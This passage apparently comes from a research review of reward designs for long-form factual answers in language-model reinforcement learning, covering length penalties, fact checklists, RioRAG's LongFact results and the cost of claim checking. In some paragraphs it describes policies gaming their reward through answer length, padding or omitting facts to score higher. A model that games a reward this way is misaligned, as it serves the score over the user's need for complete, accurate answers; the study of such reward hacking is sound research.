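The settings $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ control how quickly the reward falls. Suppose that $l_0$ is 300 words, $\tau$ is 200, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2. A 300-word answer that covers 12 of 20 nuggets gets a reward of 0.60. Adding 100 words of padding lowers the reward to 0.47. If those 100 words instead cover three more nuggets, the reward is 0.58, so under these settings the policy still gets a higher reward by leaving the extra facts out.

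Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 ELI5 questions, without using the human answers. They tested the trained models on LongFact, a benchmark of questions that call for detailed factual answers. Fact recall measures how completely an answer covers the relevant facts, and information density measures how concisely it conveys them.

| Method | Fact recall (%) | Information density |
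|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with a plain prompt | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| DPO | 62.8 | 102.7 |
| RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |
| RioRAG without the length term | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| GRPO with a generative reward model's score | 54.7 | 97.2 |

On a second benchmark, RioRAG also reduced the measured rate of invented content, from 37.0% with the plain prompt to 20.9%, even though its reward doesn't penalise false statements. This may be because an answer of limited length has less room for invention when it has to cover facts from the retrieved pages.

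Without the length term, recall fell by more than 16 points, which is surprising because longer answers would normally cover at least as many facts. Wang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking through length, but they also report that the reward stayed almost unchanged as the answers grew. The policy may instead have drifted into long answers that gained it little reward, with no length term to correct the drift. With the length term, answers first grew and then became shorter while the reward held steady.

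### Comparison with a single preference score

Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length when they calculated non-length reward gain, but none of the main comparisons in these studies did so. RioRAG's information density is the closest to a length-matched comparison. The table shows how information and length changed from the starting model or, for RioRAG, from a plain prompt.

| Study | Change in information | Change in length |
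|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | More complete in 23.0% of pairs, less in 11.5% | About 5% longer |
| Kim and Seo | Not measured | 126 to 243 tokens |
| Cohen and colleagues (Llama-3.1-8B) | Informativeness score from 53.4 to 64.2 | Much longer in 13% of sampled mistakes |
| Li and colleagues (PrefBERT) | Not measured | 194 to 258 words |
| Chen and colleagues (main model) | 23.5 to 29.0 correct claims | 46 to 40 claims in total |
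| Wang and colleagues (RioRAG) | Fact recall from 49.6% to 72.8% | Rose, then fell during training |

Asking annotators a narrower question can make a reward model more reliable. Wu and colleagues' completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for their preference model. Annotators also agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better overall. Both models learn from pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, but the completeness model's labels record which answer leaves out less. This suggests that much of the trouble with an overall preference score comes from the vague question put to annotators rather than from the method of turning choices into scores.

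Marking specific errors took Wu and colleagues' annotators about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers. Checking claims takes more computation. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds, but they needed 32 high-end processors for checking alone, as many as they used to update the policy. RioRAG's reward takes 2.3 seconds per training example if its steps run one after another, about twice as long as a generative reward model. Running the steps alongside training reduces this to 0.7 seconds. InFact and PrefBERT don't search the web, but they need reference answers.

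These methods also work only where someone can specify the relevant information. A checklist suits a question about the causes of a war better than a request for advice on a difficult conversation. Even for factual questions, a complete and accurate answer can be badly organised or hard to follow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't explicitly cover coherence, style or readability.

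For these qualities, developers still use preferences. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, but adds a preference reward model's score to keep answers readable. Since that score could bring back a bias towards length, the method also penalises long or redundant answers. Chen and colleagues' judge has a similar role and may also favour longer answers. But winning the judge's comparison adds a fixed 0.1 points, so the policy can't get more from the judge by lengthening an answer that already wins.
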